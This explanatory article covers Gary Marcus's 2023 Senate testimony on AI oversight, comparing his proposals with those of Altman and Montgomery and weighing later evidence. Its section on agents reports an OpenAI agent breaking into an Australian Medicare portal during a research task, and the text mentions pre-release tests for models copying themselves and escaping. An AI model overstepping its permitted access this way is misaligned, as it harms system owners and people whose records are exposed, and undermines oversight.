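# Gary Marcus's May 2023 US Senate testimony on AI oversight

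## What was the hearing, and what dangers did Marcus describe?

On May 16, 2023, three witnesses testified to a US Senate subcommittee on how the government should oversee artificial intelligence. They were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. Marcus, the only one who did not speak for a company, warned that the new chatbots threatened democracy and that nobody could guarantee their safety. He asked for outside safety checks before mass release, a national AI agency and international coordination.

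The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its ranking member, the senior Republican. The official transcript, in the Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), covers almost three hours. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier and GPT-4, its most capable model, in March. Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the public had barely heard of the technology. Blumenthal opened by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his floor speeches. He asked what would have happened if the statement had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

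Much of what the senators said that morning was about social media, which they already believed Congress had waited too long to regulate. Blumenthal said Congress had faced the same choice with social media and "failed to seize that moment." Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, blamed the early decision to spare the industry from liability through Section 230 and did not want to repeat it. That law shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

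Marcus had turned to policy only about three months before the hearing. He had founded two AI companies and spent a decade writing mostly about the technical weaknesses of AI. Near the end of the hearing, he told Senator Cory Booker what had changed. He had predicted that the next generation of chatbots would still "hallucinate", or state invented things as fact. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot that became known as Sydney, and it advised the journalist Kevin Roose to get a divorce. Sydney's errors were roughly what Marcus had foreseen. Two earlier chatbots, Tay and Meta's Galactica, had come off the market after they misbehaved, and he expected Microsoft to withdraw Sydney too, at least for a while. When it did not, he stopped writing much about technical questions in the middle of that month and took up policy.

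### Falsehoods and unreliable answers

Marcus began his list of dangers with "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before." He said outsiders would use them to affect elections, and insiders would use them to manipulate markets and politics. Altman told Hawley that the models' power to persuade and to supply one-on-one disinformation was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Senator Amy Klobuchar gave a small example. When asked for a tweet about long lines at a Minnesota polling place, ChatGPT had written one directing voters to an invented address on Elm Street.

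The 2024 elections were the first large test of this warning, and they gave it little support. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case of AI use in that year's elections worldwide that WIRED had collected. In 39 of the 78 cases they found no intent to deceive. Candidates were polishing their campaign material, for example, or a chatbot had given a voter a wrong answer. For the other 39, they estimated that the same deception without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars per case. The best-known of these, a robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, would have been about as easy to make with a hired impersonator.

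They argue that falsehoods are hard to spread and are believed mostly by people who already agree with the message, so the cost of making them was never the main obstacle. If that is right, a machine that writes lies for free would produce more of them but win few new believers.

Other counts gave similar results. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found only 27 viral pieces of AI content across the British, French and EU elections, and the News Literacy Project, which tied 6% of nearly 1,000 false claims about the US election to generative AI. Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that crude fakes made without AI were seven times as common in the US is based on the same News Literacy Project list, so it is not separate confirmation. All such tallies include only what somebody noticed and recognized as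 AI, so they would miss most fluent text from fake accounts. The Munich Security Conference also judged the effect on the 2024 elections negligible so far, but warned against complacency because the tools make it easier for new actors to get involved.

One part of the warning holds despite these counts, because it requires only that the public know fakes are possible, even if few exist. Marcus said that as fabrications spread, "anybody can deny anything", and he quoted a lawyer who had told him that defendants were starting to dismiss genuine evidence as made up. Kapoor and Narayanan list this problem, known as the liar's dividend, among the real dangers of AI.

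Marcus said many of the other risks came from AI systems being unreliable. A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. An open-source model seemed to have played a role in a person's suicide and had never pointed the person to human help. Another system, available to millions of children, had helped a user who claimed to be 13 plan what false story to give her parents so that she could travel with a man of 31. Later, under questioning, Marcus said medical and psychiatric advice also needed tight rules.

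These anecdotes show that such failures happened, but not how often. Marcus gave the senators a reason to expect more of them when he told Mazie Hirono that developers collect examples of harmful content and the system checks whether a new request resembles them, which is much narrower than understanding harm. When asked afterwards about teenagers, Marcus (2023) wrote in *Replies to Senate Queries* that he did not "immediately see a way to guarantee their safety." In 2024 this more modest warning held up better than the one about mass deception. Kapoor and Narayanan report that chatbots often got election questions wrong, and late in the US campaign Google and OpenAI stopped theirs from answering such questions.

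### Hidden influence

The third danger Marcus described was that chatbots would "clandestinely shape our opinions", perhaps more than social media can. The companies that chose the training data would steer society without anyone seeing it, even if they didn't intend to. A model trained on The Wall Street Journal will answer differently from one trained on Reddit, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on. As evidence, he cited a newspaper article and one academic paper, *Interacting with Opinionated Language Models Changes Users' Views*, which he told the senators had not yet been peer reviewed.

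The evidence that AI can change minds is much better now. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

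The AI's advantage came from writing far more, far faster, and making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made only about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up, which bears directly on Marcus's concern about "persuasive lies".

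But when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

All of these people also knew they had signed up for a conversation about the issue, whereas Marcus worried about influence that nobody notices. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the closest test of that, a field experiment with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary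 chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

That seriously weakens the case for the word "clandestinely" but does not refute it, because the experiment covered only one policy for two months. Marcus had in mind slanted answers on every subject, for years, from a handful of companies, and a one-point shift across hundreds of millions of users could still decide a close vote. The choice of company does seem to matter. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

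There is no sign of this persuasive ability outside of studies. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects ought to be visible by now, and they are not. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon similarly cautions in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that the ability is real, but turning it into influence may be harder because people have to be willing to sit through the conversation.

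### Agents with internet access

Marcus's fourth danger was software that acts with little human supervision, now called AI agents. He gave it only a few sentences in his statement, but it has held up best. Within a month of GPT-4's release, OpenAI had released plugins for ChatGPT, and within weeks outside programmers had built Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model write source code and use the internet. "Auto-GPT frightens me," he told Hirono, because of the cybersecurity risks. Speaking to Blumenthal, he distinguished between a system that only searches the web, which was probably fine, and one that can order equipment or chemicals.

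In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Officials said it had been working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The public learned of the breach in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, a remark Kobie (2026) used in the headline of a report for IT Pro.

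A single breach does not show how common such breaches are, but this one followed the mechanism Marcus described, in which code plus internet access has "difficult-to-predict security consequences." He was wrong mainly about who would be involved. In 2023 he spoke of criminals and of hobbyists' software, but this agent belonged to the leading company in the field and had an ordinary research task.

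### The "perfect storm", spoken and written

Marcus described the dangers as a "perfect storm" of irresponsible companies, release on a huge scale, too little regulation, and inherently unreliable systems. These four factors make each other worse. An unreliable program that would be a nuisance to a thousand users becomes a public problem when a company rushes it out to 100 million people with no outside check.

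Marcus argued against relying on the companies to be careful. Their preferred plan, he said, came down to "Trust us", and the sums at stake were too large for that. He gave the example of OpenAI, which had begun by promising to work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Seven years later, in his telling, it was largely beholden to Microsoft and part of a search-engine rivalry that had pushed Google's parent company, Alphabet, to rush out products. Altman answered parts of this that morning, saying that a nonprofit still governed OpenAI and that its income came from subscriptions and developer fees, not advertising. Marcus, who was sitting beside Altman, said he could see that Altman's fears were sincere. His argument was about incentives, not bad faith, and it would apply even to a company run by decent people because, as he told Booker, others can buy such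 a company and do what they like with it.

Marcus also submitted a written statement, which includes two passages missing from his spoken testimony. One is a news story that GPT-4 had produced on request, claiming that leaked documents showed extraterrestrials secretly manipulated the Senate. He used it to show how easily the system made up plausible nonsense. The official transcript and the text of his remarks that he published in TIME, *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, both show that he began by thanking the senators and calling the meeting historic. Some press reports wrongly placed the extraterrestrial story in his speech, and CMSWire, a trade publication, reported that he opened with it.

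The other, more important omission was Marcus's written complaint that OpenAI had not submitted to independent audits, meaning examinations by experts who do not work for the developer. Minutes before Marcus spoke, Altman had told the subcommittee under oath that OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits" before any release. Marcus did not dispute this aloud, so the senators in the room heard the assurance without his objection. He said only that scientists should evaluate systems before release and that he was glad "Sam" had mentioned it.

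### Altman's worst fear, and how soon

Marcus did press Altman over a question from Blumenthal. The senator quoted Altman's old line that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman spoke optimistically about jobs. On his turn, Marcus said that employment was surely not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is."

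When Blumenthal invited a reply, Altman said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." That last remark became one of the best-known lines of the day. It was vaguer than the sentence Blumenthal had just read out, and nobody asked Altman again whether he still believed the earlier statement.

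Marcus himself did not think such dangers were close. He said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, would eventually replace a large fraction of jobs, but not soon: "maybe let's say it's 50 years." He was even less certain about when machines would improve themselves. He said current systems already did this a little, and much more "could happen in 2 years, it could happen in 20 years."

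Fifty years from the hearing is 2073. His range for self-improvement ran from 2025 to 2043, which was so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong. He said the range was wide because some of the basic methods had not yet been invented, which made dates hard to set.

Altman hinted that more capable systems might arrive sooner, saying they were "maybe not super far" away. He approved of the hearing's focus on current risks but also wanted time spent on the risks of those future systems. Blumenthal answered that the added danger might be closer than many people appreciated.

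## What did Marcus ask Congress to do, and how did it differ from the other witnesses' plans?

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana told the witnesses to imagine being "queen or king for a day" and asked each for two or three rules in plain English. Marcus asked for a safety review, similar to that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before any wide release. He also wanted a nimble agency that would monitor systems after release and could recall them, and funding for research on safer AI. He gave more detail in replies to other senators and in written answers he sent the committee on June 13, 2023.

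### A safety review modeled on the FDA

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company starts with laboratory and animal tests, then submits its plans for human trials to the agency, which can stop the trials. These usually run in three phases, growing from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds and often thousands of patients. The agency's doctors, statisticians and chemists then review the results. They can ask for more data or consult a panel of outside experts. If they conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, the agency approves the drug for a particular condition. Afterwards the company must keep reporting side effects, and the agency can require new warnings or withdraw its approval.

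Marcus wanted any AI company planning a large release to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system's benefits outweigh its harms. Outside experts with scientific qualifications would then judge whether the company had dealt with enough of the dangers. In his written answers, Marcus compared this to academic peer review and said the examiners must be able to demand more data and further safeguards. If the case satisfied them, the company would get its license. After release, auditors would keep checking the system for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and the agency could order it off the market.

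Late in the hearing, Marcus also told Blumenthal that a company could release a system to a million or 10 million people, but not to 100 million or a billion. This resembles the phases of a drug trial. Problems would then show up while there was still time to "close the barn doors before the horses leave."

The comparison with the FDA is weakest at the approval decision. The FDA approves a drug for a named condition, so its reviewers know which benefit to measure. A chatbot has many uses, so reviewers would have to weigh benefits such as help with homework against harms such as bad medical advice. Marcus did not say how they should do that, or how much evidence would be enough.

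AI systems also change after release. Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that a warning system for sepsis might work perfectly in one hospital and fail in another with different staffing, and that a medical tool that is safe today could change once it learns from new data. The article concludes that the usual testing before sale doesn't work for such tools. That goes too far, since a test can still catch faults present on the first day, but the problem does explain why Marcus also wanted review after release. "We need both predeployment and postdeployment," he told Senator Peter Welch. A company can recall a chatbot that runs on its own computers by switching it off, but nobody can reliably recall a program that thousands of people have already downloaded.

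Marcus asked for research money because he thought current technology was poor at behaving ethically and honestly. He wanted to fund models that could reason about what they were doing, and mentioned the "AI constitution", a written set of principles that guides a model's behavior. In a later newsletter essay, he called Anthropic's version of this idea clever and the best available, but inadequate. He also told Booker that scientists had not yet produced good tools for detecting misinformation or a widespread rise in cybercrime. Neither Altman nor Montgomery included research money when listing their proposals for Kennedy.

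### Users, capability or use

The three witnesses disagreed most about which systems the rules should cover. Marcus focused on the number of users. He mentioned 100 million people to Kennedy, Hawley and Blumenthal, and said of anything released on that scale, "Somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." He never proposed an exact legal threshold, and he left open how to treat a product with, for example, 20 million users. In writing, he added that small research releases should need little more than "simple registration", while larger ones should face much heavier scrutiny. He thought similar issues would arise with driverless cars and large fleets of robots.

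This approach did not restrict research. Marcus had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he told Hawley he had taken it "spiritually, not literally." He wanted a moratorium on deployment instead, until companies had good safety cases.

Altman told Senator Kennedy he would form an agency that licensed "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He would also require independent audits and make models pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

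Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should be. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, although the threshold would have to move as methods became more efficient. He preferred to define the line by capability, which he called harder but more accurate. His examples were a model that can manipulate a person's beliefs or behavior and one that could help create new biological agents. He wanted startups, researchers and open-source developers below the line to work under a different framework.

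Altman told Hirono that the licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) likewise supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models, and said that how to define such models was still an open question. OpenAI could therefore have gone on selling GPT-4 without a license. That is hard to reconcile with his suggestion of a licensing threshold based on a model's ability to persuade, because he had told Hawley the same morning that he was already worried about that ability.

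Each threshold would miss some dangers. The system that coached a supposed 13-year-old on lying to her parents could do harm without being very capable. Marcus cared that it was available to millions of children, but Altman's plan would not have counted that. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would be dangerous with only a hundred users, and Marcus's plan might let it through because it treated small research releases lightly. A law could use both thresholds, though neither man suggested it.

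Montgomery objected to regulating the technology at all. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, compared AI to a wrench, which can help assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes depend on what people use them for, and hardly at all on the wrench. IBM called its plan "precision regulation", and it had four parts:

- stricter rules for riskier uses, so that a system that helps decide who gets credit or a job faces more than one that recommends restaurants
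- a clear official list or definition of high-risk uses
- disclosure, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system
- impact assessments for high-risk uses, in which companies test their systems for bias and other effects on the public and attest that they have done so

Under Montgomery's plan, companies would do these assessments themselves, whereas Marcus wanted outsiders to do them. But her written testimony also called for developers to disclose technical information about their models and training data. That rule would apply to the technology whatever its use, which brought her closer to Marcus than her wrench comparison suggests.

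Montgomery also preferred existing regulators. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the US should have an AI agency, she said, "I don't think so." She later told Booker she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a nimble agency that did monitoring. But in her written answers, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), she returned to IBM's original position. She called for enforcement by existing agencies with technical expertise, a way of finding gaps in their powers, and federal preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same concerns. She opposed a private right of action, which would let harmed people sue without waiting for an agency.

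| | Marcus | Altman | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the strictest rules | Number of users, with heavy scrutiny near 100 million | Computing power or, preferably, capability | A high-risk use |
| Would they cover GPT-4? | Yes, if widely released | No license needed | Only in high-risk uses, apart from disclosure |
| What the company must do | Make a safety case | Get a license and pass set tests | Assess its own system's impact |
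| Who checks | Outside experts | A new agency and independent auditors | The company, with existing agencies enforcing the rules |
| After release | Independent audits and possible recall | Possible loss of the license | Monitoring and retesting by the companies that use high-risk systems |

### Plugins and Auto-GPT under each plan

Marcus's plan would have scrutinized ChatGPT's plugins the most, but none of the plans would clearly have stopped Auto-GPT, which he traced to those plugins. Plugins connected ChatGPT to outside services, and Marcus (2023) warned in *Controlling AI* that they could access the internet, read and write files, and impersonate people, for example to trick someone into giving up a password.

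Under Marcus's plan, OpenAI would have needed a safety case before offering plugins to all of ChatGPT's users. Outside security experts could have asked how the company would prevent password theft and demanded more tests or safeguards. If OpenAI had started with a small research release, it might only have had to register.

Auto-GPT, Marcus's own example, falls outside the threshold of 100 million users he gave elsewhere, because a new open-source program starts with far fewer. Yet he told Hirono that before such a release an external agency should "need to be reassured" about cybersecurity. Reviewers might have foreseen Auto-GPT while examining OpenAI's products, but it used GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface for developers, not through plugins, so they would have had to examine that interface too.

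Under Altman's plan, neither product would have needed a license, because GPT-4 itself didn't need one. A limit on computing power would also have missed plugins, which gave the model new abilities without retraining. A limit on capability could have covered them if testers had tried the model with its tools attached. OpenAI had already done some testing of this general kind. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) reported that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, made a preliminary evaluation of how well GPT-4 could carry out certain autonomous actions before its release.

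Montgomery's rules would have depended on how people used the software. A plugin that books a restaurant table would have needed little beyond disclosure, while one that screens job applicants would have needed an impact assessment. Auto-GPT had no fixed use, so there would have been nothing to assess until somebody put it to a high-risk use. A person who used it to break into a computer would have faced ordinary criminal law, but only after the break-in.

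### Licenses, audits and liability

Marcus's position on licenses is easy to overstate. Graham asked Altman whether AI tools should need a license, and Altman said yes. Graham then asked him whether the best way to oversee them was an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and turned to Marcus for his view. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Marcus replied "Absolutely" to the question about an agency. He had used the same word earlier to agree that people should be able to hold companies liable for harm.

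Marcus first tied a license to safety in his answer to Hirono, when he said a developer would have to make a safety case "in order to get that license." He gave a different reason in his written answers, where he wanted "licensing and watermarking" of all deployed generative AI systems so that investigators could trace harms to whoever was responsible. A watermark marks a system's output to show where it came from.

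The government can refuse a license that depends on a safety case, while a license that helps investigators trace harm works more like a car's license plate. Marcus did not explain how the two kinds of license fit together, or how licensing every deployed system fits with simple registration for small research releases. Perhaps he meant little more than registration for the small releases. In *Controlling AI* he avoided the word "license" and asked for an "approval process" for AI released at large scale.

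Marcus and Altman also both asked for independent audits, but of different kinds. Altman wanted experts from outside the company and the agency to judge whether a model met stated safety thresholds, such as a percentage score on a particular question. Marcus wanted the government to mandate audits after release and scientists to help decide what to measure. His reason, he told Blumenthal, was that a good score may show only that a model memorized the answers if its training data contained the test material. Auditors can't check for this without seeing the data, so a company could pass the kind of audit Altman proposed with a score that means very little.

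Altman also claimed less in his written testimony than in his spoken assurance that OpenAI already used independent audits. He wrote that outside experts had given feedback and looked for weaknesses, and that the company was still "exploring additional possibilities for external validation."

Marcus and Altman agreed that the law needed a new liability framework but would have divided the blame differently. Altman wanted AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users to share responsibility according to the choices each controls. Courts would consider, for example, whether the developer had built reasonable safeguards and whether the user had bypassed them. Marcus wanted companies to be liable for harm they cause indirectly, as when someone uses their tools to mass-produce misinformation or run large numbers of bots for cybercrime. Altman's plan would give a careful company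 a good defense in those cases. Montgomery thought existing common law could mostly handle the problem without a new framework, but she agreed that Section 230 should not protect AI.

### Copyright and training data

Blumenthal asked all three witnesses in writing how to compensate the people whose work trains AI. Marcus wanted companies to pay for copyrighted work and to use it only if its owners opted in. Government inspectors could ask whether a given artwork was in a system's training data, and the companies would pay for the inspections. After perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and pay their sources would lose the right to use copyrighted material.

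That deadline would have been hard to meet, since Marcus himself wrote that the technology for tracing sources did not yet exist. Altman preferred to let owners opt out and cited OpenAI's payments for specialized content, including a deal with Shutterstock. Montgomery said website owners could already use a standard file to tell automated programs to keep away, but that more needed to be done.

### A national agency and a global one

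Durbin asked which existing agency could deal with the dangers Marcus had described. Marcus said several could help, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, but that the country probably needed a "Cabinet-level organization." He said there were too many risks, and too much to keep up with, for each agency to act on its own. In writing, he said the new body should coordinate existing agencies, look out for new risks and opportunities, and find gaps in the law.

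Marcus suggested the FDA's organization chart as a starting point. A commissioner would lead the agency, and each director might oversee one kind of AI, such as chatbots or driverless cars, or one kind of risk, such as cybercrime. But the FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services and does not have Cabinet rank. He listed a national agency and an FDA-like review as separate proposals and did not say whether one body should run both.

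He also wanted two kinds of international institution. One was a research center for AI safety, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. He had first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, with medicine in mind, because he thought some problems were too complex for a single laboratory and not profitable enough to interest large companies. Such a center could develop safer systems but would have no authority over systems built by others.

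The other was an agency to help govern AI. Marcus and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed it in The Economist in April 2023. Marcus's *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together to Mitigate AI Risk* quotes their call for a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI. Governments, large technology companies, nonprofits and universities would back the agency, which would look for both technical solutions and ways to govern AI. Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, notes that the Economist essay suggested modeling it on either the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, or the "softer" International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for its member countries to enforce.

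Marcus wanted global oversight mainly so that countries would coordinate their rules. In Fox News' *Do we need a UN for AI?*, he complained that 37 countries had passed AI laws in a year, "each of them doing their own thing." He told Durbin that companies would not want to train 190 models, one for each country, which would use a huge amount of energy. That exaggerates the problem, because a company can follow many national rules, such as those on labeling or age limits, without training a new model. Still, a single set of safety tests would spare companies from repeating the same review in every country.

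Before the hearing, Altman told Marcus that he supported an international agency. Marcus replied that he should tell the Senate. He didn't expect Altman to do it, but Altman spoke up as soon as Marcus had raised the idea. Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent and argued that the plan could work because advanced models depend on a limited supply of specialized chips and on companies over which the United States has power. The United States could therefore set standards that other countries would have to work with. Marcus had relied more on goodwill and shared interest. But Altman was less attached to a new institution, and told Graham that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization" as long as the controls had global effect.

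Marcus acknowledged that he had not worked out parts of his plan. When Durbin asked how an international body would get the authority to regulate everyone fairly, he said that was "probably over my pay grade." Senator Chris Coons asked which organization should bring countries together. Marcus said the United Nations, UNESCO and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) should be involved, but that he was not qualified to choose the right model. In June he wrote that he was not an expert on the structure of regulatory agencies either. He advised Booker to hold international meetings "very quickly" with people who knew how to build such agencies.

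## How did senators and commentators respond?

Most of the senators who took a position on a new AI agency liked the idea. Durbin could not recall when large companies had last come before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." He summarized their message as "stop me before I innovate again" and said many senators had based their careers on keeping government out of the way.

Graham compared AI to nuclear power, noting that companies need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a plant and must follow its rules on how to build it. He wanted an AI agency that could also revoke licenses, since a company that might lose its business has a reason to be careful. When Montgomery said IBM saw no need for a new agency, he told her he could not understand that view of "the most transformative technology maybe ever." His comparison fits Altman's plan better than Marcus's,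 though, because a nuclear license comes before construction, whereas Marcus would have let companies build and test freely until they wanted a mass release.

Senator Welch said it was "impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology" and that "we absolutely have to have an agency." He said Congress had set up commissions when railroads were harming farmers' interests and when Wall Street had no rules, and that AI had reached the same point. He and Senator Michael Bennet were about to reintroduce a bill to create a digital commission. Senator Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars.

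Other senators were less sure about the witnesses' proposals. Kennedy said of Marcus's FDA-style review, "I'm not sure I agree with it, but that's a good one." He had asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by rushing to regulate. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover "the vastness of this game-changing tool." She also thought Montgomery's proposed rules for particular uses were too narrow, because the same program can write both jokes and election lies.

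### Would the companies capture the agency?

Hawley thought an agency might work, but said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate." This is known as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it should be watching. He thought this had been the pattern in America for a hundred years.

Marcus had already raised the danger of regulatory capture himself. When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said it could slow American companies so much that China got ahead, or impose costs that OpenAI could afford but a small company couldn't. Marcus agreed and added that the government might only appear to act while heavy requirements "keep out the little players."

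In "Two Models of AI Oversight", an essay of June 12, 2023 that he later republished in *Controlling AI*, Marcus called the hearing in many ways the highlight of his career, but feared that governments would write rules that "entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity." A White House meeting in May between Vice President Kamala Harris and technology executives had given him a sinking feeling, and the announcements hardly mentioned scientists. He wanted independent scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society at the table, and "regulation—with teeth."

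Many people were asking whether Altman really wanted to be regulated. Marcus still thought Altman was at least partly sincere, but said this made no difference. Microsoft was rumored to have access to all of OpenAI's models, so its chief executive, Satya Nadella, could race ahead whatever Altman wanted. Marcus wrote that nobody would let drug companies regulate themselves, and that AI companies shouldn't be allowed to either.

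This answers only part of Hawley's objection. Independent scientists can improve the rules while the government is writing them, but Hawley was talking about the decades afterwards, when the scientists have returned to their research and the companies are still lobbying. The independent audits Marcus wanted would help more, provided the auditors could publish their findings.

Marcus had a better answer to the worry about small companies, but he didn't use it when Welch asked. His full safety review would begin near 100 million users, and a company with that many users is no longer small. However, his written answers of June 13 called for licensing every generative AI system in public use, which would remove some of that protection for small companies unless their licenses were very cheap.

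### Money and scientists

Blumenthal, a former federal prosecutor who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, supported new rules but warned the witnesses that enforcing them would take money and scientific expertise. "You can create 10 new agencies," he said, but without those resources "you guys will run circles around them." He said regulation had produced five failures for every success, including at the FDA and the IAEA, which Marcus and Altman had held up as models.

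Marcus did not really dispute this. In his written answers, he said the "fundamental challenge" was that AI moves faster than government, a problem made worse because nobody fully understands how the systems work. In the week of the hearing, a TechCrunch interviewer had asked him where impartial examiners would come from if everyone who understood the technology already worked for a company. Marcus replied that neither he nor the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worked for one. He estimated that 100,000 computer scientists had some relevant expertise, and said not all of them worked for Google or Microsoft. But he admitted that finding enough auditors, and giving them a reason to do the work, was "a real worry."

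An agency might need only a few hundred of those scientists, so there seem to be enough of them. Paying them and getting them access to AI systems is harder. Marcus told Blumenthal that an enforcement body must be able to examine the systems and their data and run its own tests. Without that access, even excellent scientists could judge a product only from the outside.

Senator Kennedy unintentionally showed how a shortage of experts can lead to regulatory capture. He asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations for other people. An agency that filled its posts from OpenAI's recommendations would be letting a company it regulates choose its staff.

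Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told CNBC (2023) that a new agency would "completely slow down any progress on regulation," because the government could not properly fund the agencies it already had. Several other researchers told the network that officials should first enforce existing laws, such as those against discrimination. That put some of the industry's sharpest critics closer to IBM's position than to Marcus's. But Coons had already told Montgomery that the existing regulators lacked both resources and legal powers, and she agreed, so either plan would need a lot of new money.

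### Lawsuits instead of an agency

Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He preferred a federal private right of action that would cover harms such as false medical or election information and allow class actions. Altman thought people might already be able to sue, but Hawley said no federal law guaranteed that right.

Marcus thought relying on lawsuits would "make a lot of lawyers wealthy" but be too slow, since a case can take ten years or more. Senator Hawley asked if he seriously thought the courts were slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways they were. Hawley replied by asking how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion, arguing that the threat of a lawsuit influences companies long before a verdict.

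A company afraid of losing a case in ten years may well fix its product now, which answers much of Marcus's complaint that lawsuits are slow. His other argument, that the law has gaps, is stronger. Courts can deal with one false statement about one person, but he saw no legal approach to "wholesale misinformation", where a foreign actor produces billions of false items. Such a campaign may harm a whole country without harming any one person enough to bring a case, and the people behind it may be out of a court's reach. He also said nobody knew whether Section 230 protected AI companies. Hawley said Congress could easily settle that, and Marcus agreed it would be an important start. He said he was "in no way asking to take litigation off the table."

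Investors revived Hawley's argument in 2026. In an interview that David Sacks shared online, Joe Lonsdale called for holding AI companies liable and attacked regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, published on September 17, agreed with them about liability but said the attack on regulation "simply doesn't follow." Aviation has both, and he thought commercial flying would not be safe without rules on matters such as design. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, backed him, noting that cars, drugs and financial services all have government standards, compliance checks and incident investigations as well as liability.

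Marcus overstated his case when he wrote in a post that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation. Montgomery had told the Senate in 2023 that companies are already responsible for discrimination in their lending or hiring, whether they relied on a person or an AI tool. Hawley had moved closer to Marcus's position. On the day of the post, he called for making AI companies liable for "whatever bad stuff their bots do," and Marcus now described him as a firm champion of both liability and regulation.

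The columnist Andy Kessler still thought liability did far more than regulation to make companies safe. In *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, Kessler (2026) cited BMW and Mercedes, which had German approval for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road and paused the rollout in 2026. The companies blamed costs, but Kessler was convinced they feared paying for crashes that would otherwise be the driver's fault. Even if he is right about their motive, the carmakers had needed official approval first, so both regulation and liability applied to these cars.

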